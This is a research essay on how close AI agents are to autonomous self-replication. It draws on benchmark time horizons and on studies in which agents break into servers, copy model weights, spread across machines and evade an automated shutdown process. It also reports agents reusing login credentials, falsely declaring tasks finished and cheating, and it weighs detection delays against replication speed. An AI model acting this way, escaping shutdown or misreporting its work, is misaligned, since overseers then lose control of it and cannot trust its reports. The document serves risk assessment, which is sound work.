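The best available test of time horizons outside software is OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long tasks that XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original OSWorld. The tasks use services such as email, banking, team chat and application portals, and some resemble the paperwork involved in replication. In one, an agent fills in an application for a student visa document and has to notice that the financial certificate shows less than the required amount. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed, asked a simulated user for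 a better certificate, checked it and submitted the application. In weaker runs, the agent submitted the application with the evidence missing.

However, the benchmark leaves out some obstacles a real agent would face. XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 websites, partly because live sites change their layout and block automated visitors. The copies make the results reproducible, but they omit this blocking, which is among the things most likely to stop an agent from opening an account. The visa task also provides a user who has the right documents, which a replicating agent would lack.

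Agents can sometimes do computer tasks without using the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on OSWorld 2.0 working through code, files and programming interfaces. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, for example by changing a program's internal state or reusing login credentials. This makes computer use more like software work and might help agents on a carelessly built website, but on a bank's website it might closely resemble an attack.

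### Whether computer use is two years behind

If the computer-use horizon was about 2 minutes in March 2025 and doubled every four months, it should have reached 32 minutes in July 2026 and 45 minutes in September, and it should reach about an hour in November. If it doubled every seven months instead, it would reach 14 minutes in November.

Results on the original OSWorld no longer distinguish these predictions. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces official results for a revised version of the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2% as of August 2026. If every task took 2 minutes, a score of 86.0% would imply a time horizon of 16 minutes with β at 0.6, but more than two hours with β at 0.3.

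OSWorld 2.0 is hard enough to be informative, but its two kinds of score are easy to confuse. Full completion is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Partial credit is the average share of the available marks that an agent earns. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on full completion and 54.8% on partial credit. The 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is partial credit, so it is comparable to the 54.8%. Comparing it with the 20.6% would suggest that agents became three and a half times better in a few months.

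Time horizons are based on whether each attempt passes or fails, so full completion is the right score to use. The later results in the table come from Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks. The last column shows the result of applying METR's method to the full-completion score, with β set to 0.6.

| Model | Who ran it | Full completion | Partial credit | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
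| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 13.0% | 49.5% | 8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | 25 minutes |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | 30 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | 30 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | 55 minutes |
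| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not given | 72.6% | none |

These horizons rely on XLANG Lab annotators' time estimates for each task. XLANG Lab groups the tasks into five bands, from under 45 minutes to 163–360 minutes. In the calculation, each task in the shortest band counts as 25 minutes, and every other task counts as the geometric mean of its band's limits.

Taken at face value, the four-month prediction was fairly accurate. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has an implied horizon of about 30 minutes, against a predicted 32. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has an implied horizon of about 55 minutes, against a predicted 45. Opus 4.8 was below the prediction in June, with 15 minutes instead of 27. Software agents had passed half an hour by late 2024 and reached about an hour in early 2025, so computer use appears to be about 18 to 20 months behind software, slightly less than the two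 years that METR's comparison implied.

There are several reasons not to trust the match too much:

- With β at 0.3 instead of 0.6, Opus 5's horizon would be about 13 minutes, close to the 10 that a seven-month doubling time predicts for July. With β at 0.9 it would be about 40.
- Most of the scores are on different terms. The benchmark's August release changed both tasks and grading, and Anthropic made further changes for its Fable 5.1 run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists computer use among the model's largest gains, but the 41.7% may owe something to the changes.
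- Companies with an interest in the result ran many of these tests. Snorkel AI, which ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol independently of the companies that made them, is one of the benchmark's co-authors. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* notes in September that nobody had updated the official leaderboard since 25 June.
- The 2-minute starting point comes from other benchmarks with much shorter tasks. A new benchmark also tends to contain what current models find hard, which would make the horizons on OSWorld 2.0 too short.

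OpenAI's and Google's most recent results don't help estimate the horizon, because they are reported only as partial-credit scores. Still, if the horizon had stayed at 2 minutes or grown as slowly as Tesla's, full-completion scores would have been about 5% or 7%, respectively. The actual scores rule out both possibilities unless the slope is very shallow. The evidence supports fast growth in the computer-use horizon, probably closer to the recent pace for software than to the older pace of doubling every seven months.

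### Long tasks, and short ones that stay hard

*OSWorld 2.0* argues that time-horizon trends on software tasks transfer only partially to computer use, because many tasks that people find quick are still hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. The paper gives the example of a pop-up that drifts around a booking page. A person closes it easily, but an agent clicks where the button was in its last screenshot.

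The pop-up is an exception to the link between time and difficulty, but the percentages are weaker evidence. Only 25 of the tasks take less than 45 minutes, so the 11.1% must be one or two tasks. An agent with a short horizon should also often fail at tasks this short. With an 8-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, it would complete a 20-minute task only 31% of the time. In addition, the paper calls a task easy only if five models, including two much weaker ones, average more than 70% partial credit on it.

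Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, 19% of those between 45 and 90 minutes, and 17% and 5% of those in the next two time bands. It completed none of the 17 tasks longer than 163 minutes, nor did the other three models for which XLANG Lab gives this breakdown. The curve fitted to GPT-5.5's results has a slope of about 0.6, much the same as on METR's suite. The slope is about 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 0.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

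All three slopes are above METR's cutoff of 0.25, but each has a standard error of at least 0.25, so the true slopes could be lower. This mildly supports using horizons outside software. Computer use seems to follow a similar curve at a lower level, so it is a better candidate for the constant-lag argument than videos or freelance jobs, where length and price had little relation to success.

If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints independently 54.8% of the time, it would complete a whole task about once in 11 million attempts. Opus 4.8 completed one in five. Success must therefore be strongly correlated across checkpoints, so multiplying the probabilities of success at each step of replication could greatly underestimate an agent's chance of completing them all. The correlation may be weaker in replication, however, because a benchmark task has one user and one set of files, while a bank's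 decision may have little to do with how well an agent writes to customers.

Partial credit would be worth little for many of the steps. One agent took 493 actions on an expense claim and earned 76% of the marks. It filled in five expense lines and attached three documents, but entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left out some images. An employer might send that claim back for correction, whereas a cloud provider may simply reject an application with one wrong field.

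The agent would also have to determine whether it had succeeded. In 83% of its runs, GPT-5.5 stopped or declared the task finished when it still had work left or hadn't checked the result properly. No model that XLANG Lab examined spent more than 7% of its effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per completed task, for work that takes a person a median of 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 cost about $200 per completed task. An agent that had to cover its own costs would struggle to make money at those prices. Steel.dev reports that Simular's agent cost $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task, so costs may already be falling quickly.

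### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the other field with useful recent time horizon estimates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long its cyber tasks would take an expert. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizons on these tasks were doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed substantially above this faster trend.

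AISI doesn't know whether those two models mark a new trend, and it can't find out from its tasks. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit therefore lets AISI compare models, but the resulting horizons understate what the models can do.

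AISI's headline horizons are also for 80% success, so its figure of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't comparable with METR's 50% horizons. Doubling times are easier to compare. AISI calculates from METR's data that 80% horizons for software have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own pre-Mythos estimate for cybersecurity stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so the two fields seem to have been improving at about the same pace.

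The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity, with ten professional security experts. The study found that AI time horizons on these tasks have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours, meaning that they succeed about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long.

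The level is much less certain. Opus 4.6's software horizon was about 12 hours, so the Lyptus figure implies a cyber horizon a quarter as long. Peters's 6-minute cyber horizon from June 2025 was about one-eighteenth of the software horizon at the time. If both were right, the cyber horizon grew thirtyfold in about eight months, doubling in less than two months each time. More likely, the two sets of tasks differ. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 50% horizon of over an hour for mid-2025, more than ten times Peters's figure for about the same date.

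AISI's cyber tasks are software tasks in form, which makes them a poor stand-in for the parts of replication that involve opponents. Somebody designed the targets' defences to keep intruders out, but nobody is defending the targets during the test. They are self-contained systems that don't react when an attack fails, and the agent can do everything by running commands.

AISI's more realistic tests have the same gap. Its two "cyber ranges" are simulated company networks in which the agent must carry out a long attack, which takes 32 steps in the range called "The Last Ones". A newer version of Mythos Preview completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. However, the networks have no active defenders, and the agent starts with access. AISI is adding active defences to its tests and doesn't claim to know how the current results would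 carry over to defended systems.

Time horizons on cyber tasks therefore strengthen the case that AI's ability to acquire computing power by technical means is improving about as fast as its ability to do software tasks. They provide little evidence about whether AI could stay undetected by opponents who respond to what it does.

### Using the spread to judge replication

Signing up with a provider that has a simple sign-up page is the replication step most similar to the tasks in these comparisons. The software curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gave an 89% chance of success on a 20-minute sign-up. Opus 5 is newer and stronger, but with a 30-minute computer-use horizon and a slope of 0.6, its chance would be only about 59%, before allowing for any measures against automated visitors. The software horizon is too optimistic for this step, though an agent that can try several such providers would probably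 get an account from one of them.

Identity checks and staying undetected have no close counterpart in any of the fields. The spread between fields could serve as a very wide range for them. Horizons in mid-2025 differed by a factor of up to 100, and doubling times ran from about four to 20 months. A step with the same horizon as software would have no delay, while a step whose horizon was 100 times shorter and doubled every 20 months would take 11 years to reach today's software level. Excluding self-driving and taking seven months as the slowest doubling time reduces the longest delay to just under four years.

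The shorter range is more plausible for steps where AI companies have a commercial reason to improve their agents, such as filling in forms and managing accounts. Time horizons on computer use started far behind and have kept growing quickly, which partly answers the earlier doubt about whether fields with short horizons stagnate. But this is only one case, and companies have worked hard on computer use because customers want it, whereas there is no such market for agents that can hide from a cloud provider.

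Nobody appears to have published a time horizon for any of the steps specific to replication, such as passing an identity check, keeping an account open or evading shutdown. AISI tests simplified self-replication tasks, but it publishes the results as success rates. Placing those on METR's curve would require knowing how long each task takes a person.

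## Test results on the replication steps themselves

In early 2023, the best model AISI tested succeeded less than 5% of the time on simplified replication tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures cover 11 of the 20 evaluations in RepliBench, AISI's replication benchmark. Its tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI still considered models unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. It also warned that an agent may succeed at a simplified task but fail at the real one.

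Three studies from 2026 made some of the steps more realistic but left out others:

- Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, put agents in charge of a service running on a group of computers while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it.
- Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had agents break into a server and set up a working copy of a language model there.
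- Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, wrote software that rents servers to run more copies of itself, and ran it in a simulated market. The software follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model.

| Test | Money | Identity check | Computers | Running copies | Staying in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | simplified | simplified | simplified | simplified | simplified |
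| Liu and colleagues | left out | left out | supplied | tested | tested against a fixed program |
| Air and colleagues | left out | left out | taken from an easy target | tested | left out |
| Dogariu and Pouwelse | supplied | left out | rented in a simulated market | tested without a language model | tested without an opponent |

### Money

In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models in AISI's tests did better at getting money and computing power than at the later stages of replication. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a model had to persuade strangers to pay it, which is the messy part of this step.

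None of the three 2026 studies required an agent to earn money. Dogariu and Pouwelse supplied the money, but their results do show how much server time a given sum buys. Their software uses its servers to share freely licensed videos and rents another server whenever it has enough bitcoin. In one simulated run, it started with €10,000 and had no income. It grew to 33 servers within 25 days, then shrank until the last lease expired on day 153. At €98 per server for 30 days, €10,000 pays for about 3,060 days of server time, which matches the servers' combined lifetime of 3,061 days.

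In another run, a simulated source paid ten times the servers' rent, although about half of the payments never arrived. The software kept 40 to 80 servers running for most of the 510 simulated days. Dogariu and Pouwelse say this shows the mechanism works when income is favorable, and that getting real users to pay is still an open problem.

A language model would cost more to keep running than this software. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware for the smaller models in their study at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. At one dollar to the euro, that would be 7 to 15 times the rent in the simulation, and €10,000 would keep ten copies running for only three to six weeks. An agent with no other funding would have to start earning money within that time.

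### Identity checks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that current models cannot reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing identity checks to gain access to cloud computing. The report came out in February 2026, but the test results it shows, which come from AISI, are for GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025), so the evidence was already a year or more behind the best models.

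Bengio and colleagues also report that agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A person with valid documents can pass an identity check in minutes, so the check seems much harder for agents than its length would suggest. This supports the sceptical case only loosely, because the half-hour figure covers only some programming tasks, which may be the ones that suit agents best. The statements about programming tasks and identity checks also may not be about the same models.

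AISI's rising scores don't show that models have become better at identity checks. A model could score 64% by always succeeding on seven of the 11 evaluations and always failing the other four. It also isn't clear whether the 11 include an identity check. AISI describes them as covering four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it.

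The 2026 studies left out identity checks, so there is no direct evidence on them for models released after 2025. Agents have since become much better at using websites, as their results on OSWorld 2.0 show. This should help them fill in an application, but they would still lack identity documents such as a passport.

### Cloud accounts and computers

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on AISI's tasks for obtaining computing power, according to Bengio and colleagues, although both models are weak by current standards. These tasks were probably easier than signing up with a provider that screens its customers.

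Dogariu and Pouwelse provide a more extreme case. Their software had no general ability and couldn't complete any task in METR's suite, so it effectively has no time horizon. Yet it rented hundreds of servers in a simulated market modelled on a real one. It succeeded because the market sells servers through an interface built for programs and doesn't check customers' identities. Where sellers work this way, an agent's time horizon is almost no help in predicting whether it can rent a server, because even the weakest agent can do so if it has the money.

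The simulation left out several things that could go wrong in reality. A person set up and paid for the first server. All later purchases went through one provider, so a price rise or an outage there would have affected every copy. The servers were ordinary storage machines, but a large language model needs specialized processors that cost more and are harder to get.

### Accounts meant for agents

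Companies and developers now offer payment tools designed for AI agents. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connectors that link agents to financial services and sorted them by how much they let an agent do by itself. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents take actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read data, with the sharpest increase in the last month of that period. AISI relied largely on the publishers' descriptions and didn't check that the connectors worked as claimed.

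Some of the newer tools are cryptocurrency wallets for agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, disputes the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets an agent pay and trade without a person approving each transaction, but it doesn't make the agent more capable, and whoever runs the agent's servers can still switch it off. Agents have also used conventional financial systems through programs, according to the survey. Blockchain payments may offer neutrality, since the system treats a payment from an agent the same as one from a person.

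Such services make the task easier without improving the agent's skill. If a person opens an account and lets an agent use it, the person has passed the identity check. The agent then only has to pay a bill, which scored 2 on the messiness scale above. An evaluator who tested agents on real websites in 2024 and again in 2026 might therefore record a large improvement that came entirely from changes to the websites.

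These tools should help an agent working for a person more than an agent working for itself. The account's owner can close it, and has good reason to if unexplained hosting bills appear. An agent working for itself would gain more from a provider willing to open an account in the agent's own name. A time horizon can't predict whether banks and large cloud companies will do this, because it is a business and legal decision.

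### Running copies

Air and colleagues ran the fullest test of this step. They gave each agent a target server with one easily exploited weakness, no further defences and hardware powerful enough to run a large model. The agent had to break in, copy a model's files to the server and start the model there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

Three of the models came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. They run on their companies' servers and can't copy their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an openly available model with about 119 gigabytes of files. The table shows how far Anthropic's three models got, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

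| Stage reached | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took control of the server | 36 of 36 | 37 of 37 | 35 of 36 |
| Copied the model's files | 8 of 36 | 32 of 37 | 35 of 36 |
| Started the model | 4 of 36 | 26 of 37 | 34 of 36 |
| Copy answered requests | 2 of 36 | 6 of 37 | 29 of 36 |

All three could break into a server this easy. The improvement from 6% to 81% in nine months came from getting better at moving large files and getting complicated software to run, which are the kinds of work METR's suite measures. OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 produced no working copy in 47 runs and GPT-5.1 produced none in 85, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36.

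The study also tested whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.4, and the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19%. Smaller models have an advantage here because there is less to copy and the copy needs less hardware. When these models broke in but failed to copy themselves, it was usually because the agent had reached the limit on how much text it could hold in memory or because the transfer had timed out. Better supporting software could fix both problems without changing the model.

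Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers had rented all four machines and made three of them vulnerable. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 9% for the second copy in the chain and 6% for the third. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor, so it would need many suitable targets. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, since few servers on the internet have both the right hardware and such a simple weakness.

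An experiment in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) supports the earlier point that an agent can make up for a low success rate on steps it can retry. An AI-driven program spread through an isolated virtual network of varied machines. Individual attempts were unreliable, but active copies kept returning to difficult machines until one copy succeeded. Owners of real machines might notice the failed attempts, though.

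The test set-up can affect success rates more than the choice of model does. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-32B, an older and weaker model than Claude Opus 4, copied itself in 70% of runs when it had direct access to the target machine. Opus 4 had a 6% success rate on a harder version of the task. Because set-ups differ this much, success rates from different studies can't be combined into a single trend.

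### Staying in operation

AISI found in 2025 that models struggled to keep access to computing power once they had it. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they told each agent to keep its service available while an automated process repeatedly reduced the number of copies running. To succeed, the agent had to get a separate copy running that the process did not affect.

Of the 21 model variants, 18 started extra copies in at least some runs, but only seven completed the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest completion rate, at 70%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50%. Mistral Small 3.1 started extra copies in every run but never completed the task. Many agents kept adding copies in the place where the process was removing them.

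Agents also tended to make too many copies. Claude Sonnet 4 made more than three copies in 90% of its runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 80%, though Gemini completed the task only 20% of the time. Extra copies are free to an agent when somebody else pays for the cluster, but a replicating agent would have to pay for them.

Of the three studies, only this one had anything working against the agent, and it posed only a weak challenge. The process followed a fixed rule, whereas a human administrator who noticed the new copy could remove that too. The test also ended once the separate copy was running, so it measured whether the agent could escape once but not how long it could keep running afterward. The models date from 2024 to May 2025, although Liu and colleagues used newer ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, elsewhere in the same report.

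Dogariu and Pouwelse covered much longer periods, but their servers had no opponent and expired only when they ran out of money. In the run with income, half the servers lasted less than about 60 days, yet the group survived because the richer servers kept starting new ones. Each server inherited a "caution" setting that determined how much money it kept in reserve. Less cautious servers reproduced about 50% faster while income was flowing, and they didn't die more often when it stopped. Dogariu and Pouwelse attribute this to the pauses in income being short. The advantage of low caution probably also depends on nobody looking for the servers, because fast growth would carry a risk of discovery if someone were.

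Air and colleagues stopped their chain after three copies and didn't measure how long a copy would survive. They note that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, which suggests copies could spread before anyone responded. However, the 10-day median is for intrusions in general, and they list several signs that would make this kind easier to spot, including very large file transfers and unusual use of expensive processors.

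### Whether success follows software horizons

AISI's figures allow a rough comparison of how fast models improved on replication and on software tasks. Success on the replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between early 2023 and summer 2025, a period of about 29 months. That is a gain of 3.35 in log odds, the scale used for time horizons, or 5.6 doublings at a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The replication horizon would therefore have doubled about every five months. Success on AISI's software tasks of an hour or more rose from under 5% to over 40% between late 2023 and mid-2025, which works out at one doubling every four and a half months.

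The two rates are close to each other and to the 131-day doubling time that METR found for the period since 2023. This gives some support to the constant-lag argument, but the match depends on replication tasks having the same slope as software tasks. With a slope of 0.3, the replication horizon would have doubled about every two and a half months. AISI also reports its figures as "under" or "over" a given value, so the true changes were larger than those used here.

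The level of performance is harder to compare because AISI hasn't published how long the replication tasks take people. A model with GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes should succeed 60% of the time on software tasks of about 85 minutes. If people also needed about 85 minutes for the replication tasks, agents would have been as good at simplified replication as at software. If people needed only 10 minutes, the replication horizon would have been eight to nine times shorter than the software horizon.

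Air and colleagues make it possible to compare individual models. At least five of the six they tested also have a METR horizon.

| Model | Released | 50% software horizon | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 1.5 hours | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 33% |
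| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 81% |

The models rank in almost the same order in both columns. Claude Opus 4 made two working copies while GPT-5, which has a longer horizon, made none, but that difference is small enough to be chance. General progress over time can't fully explain the pattern, since Opus 4.6 came out a month before GPT-5.4 and did much better. The match is still fragile, because five models would line up this closely by chance one time in 24, and the horizons come from two versions of METR's task suite. GPT-5.4's horizon is the least well sourced, and counting cheating as success would put it above Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4 also refused the task in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate to 15%, barely above the 14% for Opus 4.5.

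Horizons predicted the size of the improvement much less well. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the software horizon grew by 1.2 doublings. At a slope of 0.6, that should have raised the success rate from 16% to about 28%, but it rose to 81%.

For each model, the curve also converts the success rate into an estimate of how long the task takes a person. With the same slope, the estimate is about 36 hours from Opus 4.5's results, 13 hours from GPT-5.4's and just over 2 hours from Opus 4.6's. The task takes a person the same time whichever model attempts it, so the curve must be wrong for at least two of these models.

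The likely reason is that METR's curve averages over many tasks, while this result comes from a single task. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the METR tasks near its horizon. On any one task, a model may therefore go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding within one or two doublings of the time horizon. An evaluator who measured a 16% success rate in late 2025 and expected gradual progress would have badly underestimated the rate three months later. Software horizons may therefore show roughly when models will become able to do a technical replication step, but not how often a particular model will succeed at it.

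The results from Liu and colleagues don't follow software ability nearly as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task in 70% of runs, against 40% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also dropped to 40% when it used extended reasoning, and o4-mini scored zero while the older GPT-4o scored 20%. However, every success rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests only ten runs per model, and a difference between seven successes and four could easily be due to chance. The instructions also didn't tell the agent to set up a separate copy. Some models may have failed because they thought that wasn't allowed, in which case their scores would reflect restraint more than skill.

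In AISI's tests, the top models in 2025 did worse at copying a model onto a server than at getting money and computing power. This is also odd, because copying is the step most like METR's tasks, so software horizons should predict it best. The simplest explanation is that AISI had to simplify the money tasks more, since it couldn't let a model deal with real customers and banks the way it could let one use a real server. In that case, the comparison between steps mostly reflects how AISI built the tests. Models have probably become much better at copying since then, judging by the progress from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6.

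*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, contrasts GPT-5's horizon with an estimate, which it attributes to METR, that autonomous replication would require a horizon of weeks. Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours, made working copies in four of five runs. The researchers provided an easy target, and the agent didn't have to pay for anything or stay hidden, so this result doesn't refute the estimate. But it suggests that a single threshold is too crude, because an agent may be able to start copies long before it can keep them running.

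AI companies now have less reason to collect better data on replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has removed autonomous replication from the capability thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects decisions to release models. New measurements may therefore depend largely on government bodies such as AISI and on outside researchers, who can't easily test agents against real banks and cloud providers.

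## Evidence from agents acting in the real world

Since early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, have put AI agents in charge of small businesses with real customers and money. The agents found suppliers, recruited staff and obtained a permit from the Swedish police. But most of the businesses lost money, and people signed the leases, employed the staff and stepped in when things went wrong. These trials cover some of what the laboratory tests of replication left out, mainly earning money and dealing with strangers. They provide much less evidence about identity checks and none about evading shutdown.

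### The vending machine and the party

METR cited two real-world failures in November 2025, a party and a vending machine. The party is hard to compare with anything later because METR doesn't say in its report which agent organized it or what went wrong. The vending machine is almost certainly Project Vend, a shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

The first phase lasted about a month, according to The Decoder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a software horizon of about an hour, ran a shop made up of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. It chose the stock, set the prices and used Slack to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

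Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent for the job. The steepest loss came from metal cubes, which the agent bought in bulk and sold for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but resumed them within days.

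The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. Better models were only one reason. The agent could now also see what it had paid for each item, look up suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before replying to a request, and Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, but a fraudster with something to gain might keep trying.

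The agent was still easy to mislead. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both the agent and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A customer also convinced the agent, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for his preferred name for the chief executive. *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing a similar machine talked the agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to *Il Sole 24 Ore*.

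Anthropic gave the agent no way to make payments in this phase, so that a person would check every purchase. The improved results are therefore evidence about the agent's pricing and sales more than about whether it can handle money unsupervised.

### A shop and a café in 2026

By 2026, Andon Labs considered running vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to its launch post for a new shop, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco on 1 April. Its manager is Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, in July.

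Luna had $100,000, a corporate credit card and control of the shop's banking, bookkeeping, ordering, prices and shifts. It advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off. It also found painters online, briefed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and became the staff's legal employer. The company approves significant purchases, as Moneywise reports, and runs software that alerts the company when Luna breaks its instructions.

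Accounts differ on how independent Luna is. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, claims that no human approved its orders for greeting cards and tinned seafood. An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found that people had to rubber-stamp whatever Luna decided. One of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. The accounts are consistent if Luna makes small purchases alone and people approve large ones, but an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence.

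Luna forecast a profit within three months, but its founders called this unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, while Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. The AI had cost about $20,000.

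The true loss is probably bigger than the fall in the budget. Five months of rent at $7,500 a month, plus AI, come to $57,500. If the $20,000 of revenue went back into the budget, Luna spent about $60,000 in total. That would leave $2,500 for stock, decoration and wages, so Andon Labs must be paying some bills separately.

Luna's best-known failure concerned an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that somebody had to tell it to look the policy up. Luna then recommended dismissal, which Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. In July, another employee opened the store 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded no issue. Andon Labs also had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

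Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April and put an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, in charge. Human baristas made the coffee. By May, the café had made over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left (AP, 2026) of its original $21,000 budget (Landymore, 2026). Some of the money was spent on setting up the business, which Mona did well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers.

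Mona did worse at routine ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and it ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered too late to get any on others. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed these mistakes to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Once an old order no longer fits in the window, the agent has no record of it.

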